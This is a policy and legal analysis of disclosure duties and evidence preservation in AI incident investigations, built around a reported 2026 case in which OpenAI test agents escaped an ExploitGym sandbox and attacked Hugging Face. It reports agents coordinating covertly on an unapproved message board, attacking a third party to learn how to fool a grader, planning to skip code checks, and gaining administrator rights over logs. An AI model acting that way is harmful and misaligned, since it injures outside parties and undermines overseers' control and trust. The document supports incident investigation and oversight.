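# Disclosure duties and the reliability of evidence in AI incident investigations

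## AI incidents, evaluation results and who holds the evidence

An AI incident investigation is an attempt to establish what an AI system did, why it did so and whom it harmed. The need for such investigations has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to do things like browse the web, write and run code, buy things and test computer systems for weaknesses. Most of the evidence about an agent's conduct is on computers that its developer controls, so the developer initially decides what anyone else learns. Developers have similar control over evidence of how dangerous a model is, because they usually run the tests, keep the results and write the summaries. Disclosure duties, which are obligations to hand over or report specified information, limit that control. Some are already law and others are only proposals.

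### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a small incident in which an agent with access to its user's machine modified the system so badly that the computer became unusable. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent in a pharmacy prepares an order for ten times the right dose, but the pharmacist notices before anyone takes the medicine.

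Official definitions are mostly narrower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares laws including the EU AI Act, which limits the term "serious incident" to harm that has already happened, and California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models. SB 53's definition is broader in one respect because it includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody has yet been harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act.

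Which events are documented depends on how an incident is defined. On May 12, 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI left a note asking other agents for a file it could not access. Nobody was harmed, so under the OECD's definition this was at most a hazard. But it was an incident under the wider definition, because OpenAI had not intended its agents to communicate that way. Two months later, agents were using similar notes to coordinate an attack on another company.

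An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym, for example, measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. Developers run the model through a harness, the software and configuration around it during the test, which can greatly change the result. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. By OpenAI's own measurement, that tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product, so a figure from one setting would be badly wrong as a description of the other.

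A transcript is the stored record of one agent's run: its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. In a test of one OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Ezell and colleagues caution, however, that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

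### The Hugging Face incident by date

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, including an internal research model that it never meant to release. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another independent research group. By METR's count, roughly 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

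The dates below come mainly from three documents: *Security incident disclosure* (2026) by Hugging Face, the company that was attacked; the statement in which OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged that its models were behind the attack; and OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak during OpenAI's cyber evaluation | OpenAI |
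| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was involved | Hugging Face |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI |
| July 19 | An internal alert leads OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so in public | OpenAI |
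| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | OpenAI, METR |

The evidence for events from July 17 to July 20 comes largely from OpenAI's own records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the same sequence but takes it from OpenAI's report, so it adds no independent support. There is some independent support for the attack itself. Before Hugging Face's staff knew of any link to OpenAI, they wrote that the intruder had moved through their systems over a weekend, and July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and Sunday.

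How OpenAI found out is in dispute. OpenAI said in a July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. The technical report does not fully match either version. OpenAI's own alert came first, on July 19, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day. Making that connection required records from both companies. OpenAI staff found stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

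### Why the developer holds the evidence

Ezell and colleagues sort what an investigator needs into three groups: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. A developer can often supply all three, while a user may have little more than a memory of what appeared on the screen.

Logs matter most because they record the prompts, reasoning and actions, and because developers can delete them on their own schedule. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

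To rerun an incident, an investigator needs the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the same model version, run under the same settings. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, and by July 25 OpenAI had locked its weights away and stopped running it. This was sensible containment, but it also meant that outsiders could not try to reproduce the behaviour on the same model without OpenAI's consent.

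The agents' instructions would be easy to publish, but Forlini could not find them in OpenAI's report. It is harder to capture in a document what staff know. On June 27, two weeks before the attack peaked, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Only those people can explain what they understood at the time, and an outsider without legal powers will usually need their employer's cooperation to ask them.

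A developer can cite trade secrets to withhold even information it has already shown to a trusted outsider, and OpenAI did remove some details from METR's published report as intellectual property. Privacy and security are stronger reasons for secrecy, because logs can contain users' personal data and working passwords, and publishing those would harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. This proposal does not describe current law. They also note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings.

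Public databases do little to fill the gap, because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. EchoLeak, for example, was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that allowed an outsider to extract confidential data by email. The public advisories described the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them how and why the assistant had complied. They would have needed the logs, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's defences to do so.

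The developer does not hold all the evidence, however. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events of its own, which its staff used to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. They could not determine which model had powered the agents. They wondered whether somebody had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one, but they did not list a developer testing its own model as a possibility. An injured party tends to see the effects of an incident but needs the developer's files to establish the causes. If the injured party has noticed nothing, the developer may hold the evidence of the effects as well. On July 28 OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. An account holder who saw no sign of damage would have had little reason to investigate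 until OpenAI got in touch.

### Disclosure, candour and presentation

People often confuse three obligations that a developer might owe when it reports on such evidence. A disclosure duty covers only specified information. A duty of candour requires the developer to volunteer what the recipient needs for a true picture, including what hurts the developer. A presentation duty requires the developer not to mislead through selection, order, emphasis or wording.

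Take an invented developer, Northmere, whose agent pays invoices for small firms. After an incident, the regulator sends Northmere a form with three questions: what happened, how many customers it affected, and whether the company has corrected the fault. Northmere replies:

> In March our payment agent sent 212 payments from nine customers to the wrong accounts. We corrected the fault within two hours of the first complaint and have recovered 94 per cent of the money. The corrected agent has since made 5,000 test payments without an error.

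Assume that every word is true. Northmere has then met its disclosure duty, because it has answered all three questions.

The company has not been candid. In January one of its engineers saw the same fault in a test and warned her manager, who let the release go ahead. Forty more customers were using the same version in March, and nobody has checked their records. The regulator did not ask about either fact and had no way of knowing that it should.

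The presentation is a separate failure, because it misleads even though each sentence is accurate. The two hours are counted from the first complaint, which arrived eleven days after the first wrong payment. The 94 per cent returned all went to one large customer, and the other eight have had nothing back. All 5,000 test payments went to domestic accounts, although the fault affected only foreign ones.

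Northmere could correct one failure without correcting the other. It could mention the January warning on page 60 of an appendix and keep its three misleading figures at the front, or it could present the figures fairly and still conceal the warning. Which failure carries a legal penalty depends on the jurisdiction and on who receives the report.

Candour usually requires a developer to disclose only material items, meaning those that could change the recipient's conclusion or decision. The January warning is material to a regulator considering a fine. For a customer who wants to know whether he will get his money back, the warning matters much less than what happened to the other eight.

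### Who needs the evidence, and for what

Injured parties have the most urgent decisions. They must choose what to shut down, which credentials to replace, whom to warn and, later, whether to claim compensation. In the first few days they need to know whose system it was, what it touched and whether it is still running. A partial answer on the first day is more useful to them than a complete one after six weeks. On July 16 Hugging Face was advising its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer's data.

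Customers decide whether to protect their data and whether to keep using the product. OpenAI was in this position on July 17, when it asked Hugging Face about OpenAI's data. Three days later, it had answers that Hugging Face needed. OpenAI told its own customers there was no impact on their data or on how its products worked. A business that runs OpenAI's agents on its own systems would also want to know whether the same behaviour could occur there. OpenAI said that the test had run without the safeguards of its commercial products and that, according to a check it ran itself, its production review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

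Regulators and public prosecutors have to decide whether anyone broke the law and whether to force a change. To do this, they need records to check the developer's account against, whether or not a statute required the developer to notify them. Within weeks of the attack, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, directing it to keep everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California served an investigative subpoena in October and sued the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

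An outside investigator, meaning a person or body not employed by the developer, has to decide whether the developer's explanation of an incident is correct. That requires raw transcripts and a frank account of what is missing from them. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for sharing the transcripts. On July 21 OpenAI explained the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning, on terms that OpenAI had set, and disagreed. In its view, the agents could already produce the answers and seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Somebody designing a safer test would draw different lessons from those two explanations. OpenAI also changed its own view, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first treated the incident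 primarily as a security issue and only later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

The public decides how far to trust a developer and what rules to support. Few people will read a transcript, so they depend on summaries and totals, which are easy to get subtly wrong. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents by the time of the lawsuit, although it had told the state's investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not all of which were necessarily successful attacks. A company spokesman replied in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had made an "extensive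 and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. The difference may be innocent, because OpenAI's public page deals with effects on third parties, and a list of every loss of control during testing would naturally be longer. Both numbers could then be accurate, but a reader who had seen only the first would still have missed about two thirds of the cases.

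## What the law asks of the side that holds the evidence

Courts often decide disputes in which one side holds most of the documents. They normally let each side argue its own case and rely on the opponent to point out its flaws. An opponent who has never seen the important documents cannot do that, so judges and legislatures have developed duties to disclose them. Four sets of duties are especially relevant to AI incidents: those of prosecutors, parties in civil lawsuits, people who ask a judge for an order without their opponent present, and public authorities whose decisions are under challenge. All four are current law, but nobody designed them for AI developers reporting on themselves.

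### Prosecutors

The American rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (FindLaw), a 1963 murder case. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process, even if they act in good faith, when they withhold favourable evidence that the defence has requested and that is material to guilt or punishment. John Brady had admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in a killing, but he said that his companion, Boblit, was the killer. Before the trial, Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after the trial court had sentenced him to death and an appeal court had upheld his conviction. He wanted his guilt reconsidered too, but he got a new hearing only on his sentence, because Maryland's highest court had found nothing in the statement that could have reduced his crime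 below first-degree murder.

The opinion did not define "material", but the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Bagley* (1985), where prosecutors had not revealed that the government had agreed to pay two of its witnesses. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The probability must be high enough to undermine confidence in the verdict, but a defendant does not have to show that the jury would more likely than not have acquitted him. By then, prosecutors had to disclose material evidence even if the defense had not asked for it. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) made the duty stricter by requiring judges to weigh all the withheld items together and prosecutors to find out what the police and others working on the case know. The usual remedy for a violation is a new trial.

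In England and Wales, the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* sets out the duty of disclosure. Parliament passed it after repeated failures of disclosure had contributed to miscarriages of justice, according to the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026). In 1974, for example, a jury convicted Judith Ward over a series of bombings. Three government scientists had deliberately withheld experimental data because it might damage the prosecution's case, as Bahra and Ramble explain in *Tackling Disclosure in the Criminal Courts* (2019). The Court of Appeal later allowed her appeal and criticised the scientists for failing to assist the investigation impartially. An AI developer that left a safety test out of its report because it disliked the result would be doing something similar.

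Section 3 of the Act, published on the official legislation website as *Part I Disclosure*, requires the prosecutor to disclose any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case or of assisting the accused, or to state in writing that there is none. The prosecutor must also keep the question under review until the case ends. The police must list relevant material they do not plan to use, and the defence normally receives the list of non-sensitive items.

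An accused person who has set out his defence, and who has reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution has not disclosed something it should have, can ask the court to order its disclosure. A delay in disclosure can entitle him to have the case stopped if it denies him a fair trial, but lateness alone does not. If a failure to disclose comes to light after the trial, an appeal court can quash the conviction as unsafe.

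### Parties to a civil lawsuit

In a US federal lawsuit, each side has to request most of the evidence it wants from the other. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles a party to any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Judges assess proportionality by considering factors such as the amount at stake, the burden of producing the material and which side has access to it. Each party must volunteer some information at the start, but it only has to identify documents that it may use to support its own case. It doesn't have to disclose damaging documents until the opponent requests them.

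The lawyer who signs the response to the request certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry, and a party that discovers its answer was incomplete has to correct it. If the party refuses to hand something over, the opponent can ask the judge to order the party to do so. A party that disobeys the order may have to pay costs, and the judge may treat disputed facts as proved or even decide the whole case against it.

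It is hard to request a document without knowing that it exists. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in disputes over AI and other automated systems. A claimant needs information to justify her request, but the company does not have to give her that information until she has justified it.

By their count, courts refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where access was contested. In one refusal, a California court relied on published studies and expert testimony that came largely from the program's developer. A New Jersey court granted access in another case, noting that the developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence there could also point to a similar program whose source code another court had ordered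 released. An audit of that code had found an undocumented design choice that later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

Both of those cases were criminal, so they do not show how often civil claimants fail. But Cen and colleagues found that companies made related arguments about trade secrets and cost in civil suits against OpenAI and Meta. They propose a three-part test, based partly on proportionality and reasonable alternatives, to help judges settle such disputes, though no court has to use it.

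### Applications without the other side

An ex parte application is a request to a court made without the other side present. Judges allow this when there is no time to hear both sides, or when warning the other side would defeat the purpose, for example because they would move their money abroad. In exchange, the applicant must make what English lawyers call full and frank disclosure.

The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *Brink's Mat Ltd. v. Elcombe* (1988). After robbers stole gold worth about £25 million from the company's warehouse, the company persuaded a judge to freeze assets that it believed the robbers' associates had bought with the proceeds. The appeal judges said that an applicant must disclose all material facts, meaning those the judge needs to know to deal with the application. The applicant must also make proper inquiries first, and is responsible for facts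 that those inquiries would have uncovered. How thorough the inquiries must be depends on the urgency, the type of case and how badly the order would affect the absent person.

American lawyers have a narrower duty. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with their own changes, requires a lawyer in an ex parte proceeding to disclose all material facts the lawyer knows that the court needs for an informed decision, even if they are adverse. A lawyer who has not seen a damaging memo does not breach that rule by failing to mention it, but in England the client might still lose the order.

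In England, the applicant must present the case fairly and raise the points that the absent party would probably have made. Lord Justice Males (2024) relied on an earlier judge's summary of this duty in *Derma Med Limited & Anor v Dr Zack Ally & Ors*. Merely attaching numerous documents does not satisfy it, so putting the memo somewhere in the papers is not enough. *Full and frank disclosure means more than just putting relevant matters in evidence*, a briefing by the law firm RPC, quotes another judgment that requires the applicant to disclose whatever the defendants would have wanted the court to know. Of the four regimes, England's comes closest to combining a duty of candour with a presentation duty.

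An applicant that fails to make full disclosure can expect to lose the order, even if the judge would have granted it knowing all the facts. This is meant to deter others. The Court of Appeal's *Valbonne Estates v Cityvalue Estates* (2022) describes how a judge found four "substantial" omissions, cancelled an injunction and refused to grant it again.

But cancellation is not automatic. In the gold case, the company had not told the first judge that one defendant had apparently been open with its loss adjusters about his dealings with a solicitor who later admitted knowing where the money came from. This was material because it suggested the defendant might not have known the money was stolen. The Court of Appeal still kept the order, because the omission was innocent and the first judge would have made the same order at once had he known. Lord Justice Slade complained that defendants with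 weak cases were seizing on minor omissions. Something similar happened in *Derma Med*, where a judge cancelled an injunction for four supposed failures of disclosure. The appeal judges restored much of the protection, and Males concluded that two of the four had not been failures.

### Public authorities under judicial review

Judicial review is the procedure for asking a court whether a public authority has acted lawfully. In these cases, English courts rely on a duty of candour, which judges developed, and do not normally order the parties to exchange documents. In *R v Lancashire County Council, ex parte Huddleston* (1986), a student challenged the council's refusal to give her a grant. Sir John Donaldson said that such cases should proceed with "all the cards face upwards on the table", and that most of the cards start in the authority's hands.

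The duty applies once somebody challenges a decision. The authority must then fully and accurately explain the facts and reasoning relevant to the challenge, including anything that helps the challenger. In *Tweed v Parades Commission* (2006), Lord Bingham said that an authority should ordinarily produce a document that was significant to its decision rather than summarise it, because even a conscientious summary can distort.

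The remedies are less predictable than in an ex parte case. A judge can order disclosure, let the challenger question an official in court, or make the authority pay costs. The judge can also draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. An authority that breaches the duty may still win if its decision was lawful.

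### One memo in four proceedings

Suppose Northmere, the invented developer with the invoice agent, also has a model that tests computer networks for weaknesses. In May, the model escapes from its test environment and copies files from a hospital. An internal memo from February records that the same model had escaped from a similar environment and that an engineer stopped it before it reached anyone else's systems.

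| Proceeding | Who has the memo | Must they volunteer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors charge a contractor with steering the model into the hospital's systems | The prosecutors | In England and Wales, yes, because it could help him argue that the model acted alone. In the US, the constitutional duty applies only if there is a reasonable probability that the memo would change the result |
| The hospital sues Northmere in a US federal court | Northmere | No, but Northmere must hand it over if the hospital makes a request that covers earlier escapes |
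| Northmere asks an English judge to freeze the contractor's bank accounts without telling him, claiming that he caused the escape | Northmere | Yes, and it must draw the judge's attention to it |
| A patients' group challenges an English health authority's decision to keep using the model | The authority | Yes, if the memo is relevant to whether the decision was lawful |

If the memo is only in Northmere's files, the prosecutors do not normally have to disclose it, because they do not have it and the company is not working for them. The contractor would have to learn that the memo existed and then ask the court to make Northmere produce it. Charging Northmere as well would not help him, because the prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence to the accused does not require an accused company to volunteer evidence against itself.

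The wording of the hospital's request also matters. If the hospital asks for all documents about the May incident, Northmere could argue that the February memo is not one of them. A request for documents about every time the model left a test environment would clearly cover the memo.

### Why some parties must volunteer adverse facts

Northmere itself has to volunteer the memo in only one row of the table, the ex parte hearing, where the contractor is not there to answer. According to the American Bar Association's official comment on Rule 3.3, an advocate can normally present one side because he expects his opponent to present the other, but in an ex parte hearing there is no opponent to do so.

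Similar reasoning partly explains the duties of prosecutors and public authorities. Their opponent is present, but his ability to answer depends on what they have told him. A defendant cannot use a statement that he does not know about. In judicial review, judges usually decide on written evidence without hearing anyone question the officials who wrote it.

This explanation does not easily account for civil lawsuits. The hospital may know no more about Northmere's files than the contractor knows about the prosecutors', yet Northmere can wait to be asked before disclosing them. One difference is that prosecutors and public authorities are supposed to serve the public, so they should not want to win a case they ought to lose, whereas a private company has no comparable obligation. In *Brady*, the Supreme Court said society benefits from fair trials as well as from convicting the guilty.

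Countries also differ on whether a party must volunteer adverse evidence. English civil courts commonly require a party to disclose documents that harm its own case, even though an opponent is there to argue against it. American rule-makers adopted a similar duty in 1993, when they amended Rule 26 to make parties identify relevant information at the outset, whether or not it helped them. Many courts opted out, and in 2000 the rule-makers limited the duty to material that supports the disclosing party's case. An active opponent therefore makes a duty to volunteer adverse facts less necessary, but does not rule it out.

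Patent law supports the pattern better, with a duty that applies outside the courtroom. An American patent applicant generally deals with a government examiner, and potential rivals have little chance to intervene. Patent Office rules require the applicant to disclose information he knows is material to whether he should get the patent. If he deliberately conceals something important enough, a court can later refuse to enforce the patent. He is a private party pursuing his own interests, but the decision he seeks affects people who are not there.

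### Who decides what is material

In all these regimes, the party that holds the evidence first decides what is material, and it often has a reason to decide that a damaging item is not. The Court of Appeal insisted in the gold case that the court decides materiality, not the applicant or its lawyers. But a judge cannot review a decision to leave out a memo unless somebody learns that the memo exists. Boblit's confession came to light only after Brady's first appeal had failed. Nobody can count the items that never came to light, so the reported cases are a poor guide to how often holders decide wrongly.

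Parliament has tried to reduce prosecutors' discretion over what they disclose. The *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* originally required them, at the first stage of disclosure, to hand over material that "in the prosecutor's opinion" might undermine their case. In 2003 Parliament replaced this with an objective test, based on what somebody might reasonably think. A court can now find that an honest prosecutor was wrong, but the prosecutor still reads the material first. In July 2026 the Home Office accepted a recommendation that official guidelines should state that the test is objective, which suggests that lawyers still need reminding.

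Listing the unused material is probably a better safeguard than changing the adjective in the test. A defence lawyer who sees "engineer's memo, February, earlier escape" on a list can ask for it, even if the prosecutor thinks it is unimportant. This depends on an honest description, since she could not tell from "internal correspondence" that the memo mattered. The prosecution also withholds its list of sensitive items from the defence.

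The choice of test also affects the outcome. Suppose the contractor in the table had sent a friend messages that seem to admit steering the model. An American prosecutor could reasonably think the jury would convict him with or without the memo, and that the *Bagley* test therefore did not require disclosure. The English test is easier to satisfy, because the memo could assist the defence even if it did not lead to an acquittal. For instance, it might lead the contractor's lawyer to the engineer who wrote it, who might know of three other escapes.

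A "would have changed the result" test is also difficult to apply in advance. An appeal judge can compare a withheld item with the evidence the jury heard, but a prosecutor deciding before the trial has to predict what the witnesses will say and how the defence will respond. He can also go wrong by considering each item separately. Suppose he withholds ten items, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the verdict. Each looks unimportant, but the chance that at least one would have changed the verdict is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The Supreme Court has never put a number on "reasonable probability", but this is why its requirement to weigh the items together matters.

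A "might assist the other side" test catches more of the important evidence but takes much more work. The average case at the UK's Serious Fraud Office has around 5 million documents, according to HSF Kramer's *Criminal disclosure regime*. At one minute per document, one person working 1,600 hours a year would need about 52 years to read them all. The Home Office plans to amend its code of practice to make clear that investigators may use technology to find disclosable material and need not review every item by hand. A developer with thousands of long transcripts would also have too much to read by hand.

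Fear of omitting something can also make people disclose too much. In *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011), a US appeals court made it harder to invalidate patents over undisclosed information, partly because applicants had been flooding examiners with documents of marginal value. A developer could do the same to a regulator, either out of caution or to keep the February memo from being noticed. A broad disclosure test therefore also needs a duty covering how the information is presented.

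English ex parte law handles this tension sensibly. The test for what the applicant should disclose is fairly broad, but the judge considers the importance of the omission and the applicant's culpability when deciding how to respond. The gold company should have mentioned the defendant's openness, but it kept its order. That approach would suit incident reports better than a test based on the result, because a developer writing in the first week can usually tell that a regulator would want to see the memo, even though it cannot know whether the memo will change the regulator's decision.

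### Is a developer like an ex parte applicant?

A developer reporting on its own incident resembles an applicant for an urgent injunction. It usually knows more than its audience, and the people it harmed may have no chance to comment before the report comes out. But its position is easier in one respect. An English judge who grants an urgent injunction normally sets a date for both sides to return, so the applicant knows that an opposing lawyer will soon read its evidence. A developer's account may never get that scrutiny. METR challenged OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack after reading the agents' transcripts, but it could do so only because OpenAI had given it access.

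The resemblance has limits. There is no court to decide whether an omission was material and, more importantly, the developer is often not asking for anything. The duty of full and frank disclosure is strict because the applicant wants a judge to use the state's power against an absent person, and the judge can cancel the order if the applicant breaches the duty. If Northmere posts an account of the hospital incident on its website, there is no order to cancel. Holding every blog post to the standard of an injunction application would also discourage companies from publishing early, incomplete information that injured parties need.

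Developers might also object on grounds of trade secrecy and security, because the February memo might describe the design of an unreleased model or explain the escape in enough detail for others to copy it. But courts routinely handle confidential evidence. American judges can limit who sees a trade secret, and English prosecutors can ask a judge to decide whether the public interest requires them to withhold something. Such arrangements suggest that secrecy is usually a reason to limit who sees the memo, not to withhold it from everyone. They depend on a trustworthy recipient with secure systems, and on someone other than the developer deciding what to withhold. Not every country has an AI regulator that meets those conditions.

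The comparison is therefore convincing when a developer asks somebody with authority to make a decision based on the developer's own account. It might ask a regulator to close an investigation, or to let it restart a model the regulator had made it switch off. Those requests resemble a patent application more than a blog post, and refusing the request or reversing the decision would be a workable penalty for concealment. None of the four regimes currently imposes such a duty of disclosure on developers, so it would need a new law or a condition set by the regulator. Under such a rule, Northmere would have to show the regulator the February memo before switching its model back on, but would not have to publish it.

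## Preserving the records after an incident

A rule requiring Northmere to show a regulator its February memo cannot work if the company's email system deleted the memo in April. Agents' records are even easier to lose. Developers delete transcripts on a schedule, the temporary machines that agents work on disappear when a run ends, and staff trying to stop an incident can erase evidence of it. The developer's actions in the first hours therefore limit what anyone can establish later.

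### The first hours

Ezell and colleagues focus on which records developers should keep. The sequence recommended below combines their advice with common practice in computer security. No general legal rule requires it.

1. Stop the harm. Cut off the agent's network access and revoke its passwords and keys. Where it is safe, pause the machines instead of shutting them down, because a shutdown erases whatever is in their working memory.
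2. Suspend automatic deletion for the affected runs, and for the email and chat accounts of the staff who worked on them.
3. Copy the logs to storage that the AI system cannot reach. METR found that several agents in the Hugging Face attack had noticed they could edit or delete the logs inside their own containers, the isolated environments in which they ran. They rightly concluded that those were not the authoritative copies.
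4. Record who handled what. Each copy needs a note of who made it, when and from which machine, and of everyone who has had it since. Lawyers call this the chain of custody.
5. Keep the exact model version and its configuration, including the harness and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are.
6. Log every later change, such as a restart, a software fix or a deleted account. Otherwise an investigator may mistake the responders' work for the agent's.

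Stopping the harm comes first, even if it means losing evidence, but several people can take the other steps at the same time. OpenAI did some of this on July 5, six days before the attack peaked, after agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This did not prevent the next incident. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet realised that agents were using the server to communicate, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

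### What to keep and what it can prove

| Record | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with chain of thought | What the agent read, planned and did | Whether the written reasoning matches the process behind the action |
| A time for each action | The order of events, and whether harm came before or after a warning | Whether one event caused the next |
| Prompts | What people told the agent to do and not to do | Whether something it read later changed its course |
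| Grader code (the program that scores a test) | What the test actually rewarded | What the agent believed it rewarded |
| Permissions | What the agent was allowed to reach | Which agent acted, if several shared a password |
| Network logs | Which outside systems the agent contacted, and when | What it sent, if the traffic was encrypted |
| Model weights and configuration | Whether the behaviour recurs under the same conditions | Whether a different result is due to chance or to changes in outside websites |
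| Staff messages | What people knew, and what they decided | What they only said aloud |

The grader's code was important in the Hugging Face case. The agents could already produce the answers, but they held off submitting them because they believed the grader would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer by the wrong route. METR understands that OpenAI's version never ran this check, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking anybody. Someone with only the transcripts might have concluded that the grader was strict.

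A shared credential is weak evidence of which agent acted. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server, so a log entry with that credential would not by itself identify the agent.

Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a log of changes to each model version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Investigators would need a list of the changes to test that theory. The paper also recommends saving the state of an agent's tools before, during and after use. If a shopping agent buys the wrong item, a record of the basket beforehand may show that the user had put the item there.

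Some evidence is missing because nobody recorded it. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* points out that logging one request in a hundred can be sensible engineering but is ruinous for anyone who later needs proof. The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and will require the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They would probably not cover an unreleased research model in an internal test, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

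### When containment gets in the way of evidence

OpenAI reports that on July 20 its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also reimaged compromised machines, replacing the contents of each disk with a clean copy. These were reasonable steps against agents that had gained control of part of the company's infrastructure, but reimaging destroys any data on the disk that nobody has copied first.

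The agents had been storing files in someone's account on another company's service, and OpenAI preserved those files as part of taking them down. They included Hugging Face credentials, which led OpenAI to connect its own investigation with the attack. If staff had deleted the files without copying them, Hugging Face might have waited longer to learn whose agents had broken in.

A late copy can also be unreliable. OpenAI copied the message board for investigators on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it, so they could have altered old messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thought this unlikely, because every deletion attempt it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try, but could not rule it out.

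The most serious conflict concerned the internal research model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" this model. METR therefore could not, for instance, rerun an ExploitGym problem with an added note that the scorer ignored transcripts, to see whether the model would still try to break out.

Because the weights still exist, outsiders could regain access to this evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers let investigators work with a model on site, or through an interface that gives them more access than customers have. For a model this dangerous, OpenAI would need an environment much better sealed than the one it had in July. Refusing access for a few weeks while it built one was defensible, but deleting the weights would have been defensible only if there was no safe way to store them.

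### Reconstructing the missing times

The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore searched for points where the real time appeared in a transcript, for example because an agent had asked its computer for the date or received a web response with a timestamp. It then spaced the actions between those points evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and, 20 messages later, 14:10, this method would place the fifth message after 14:00 at 14:02:30.

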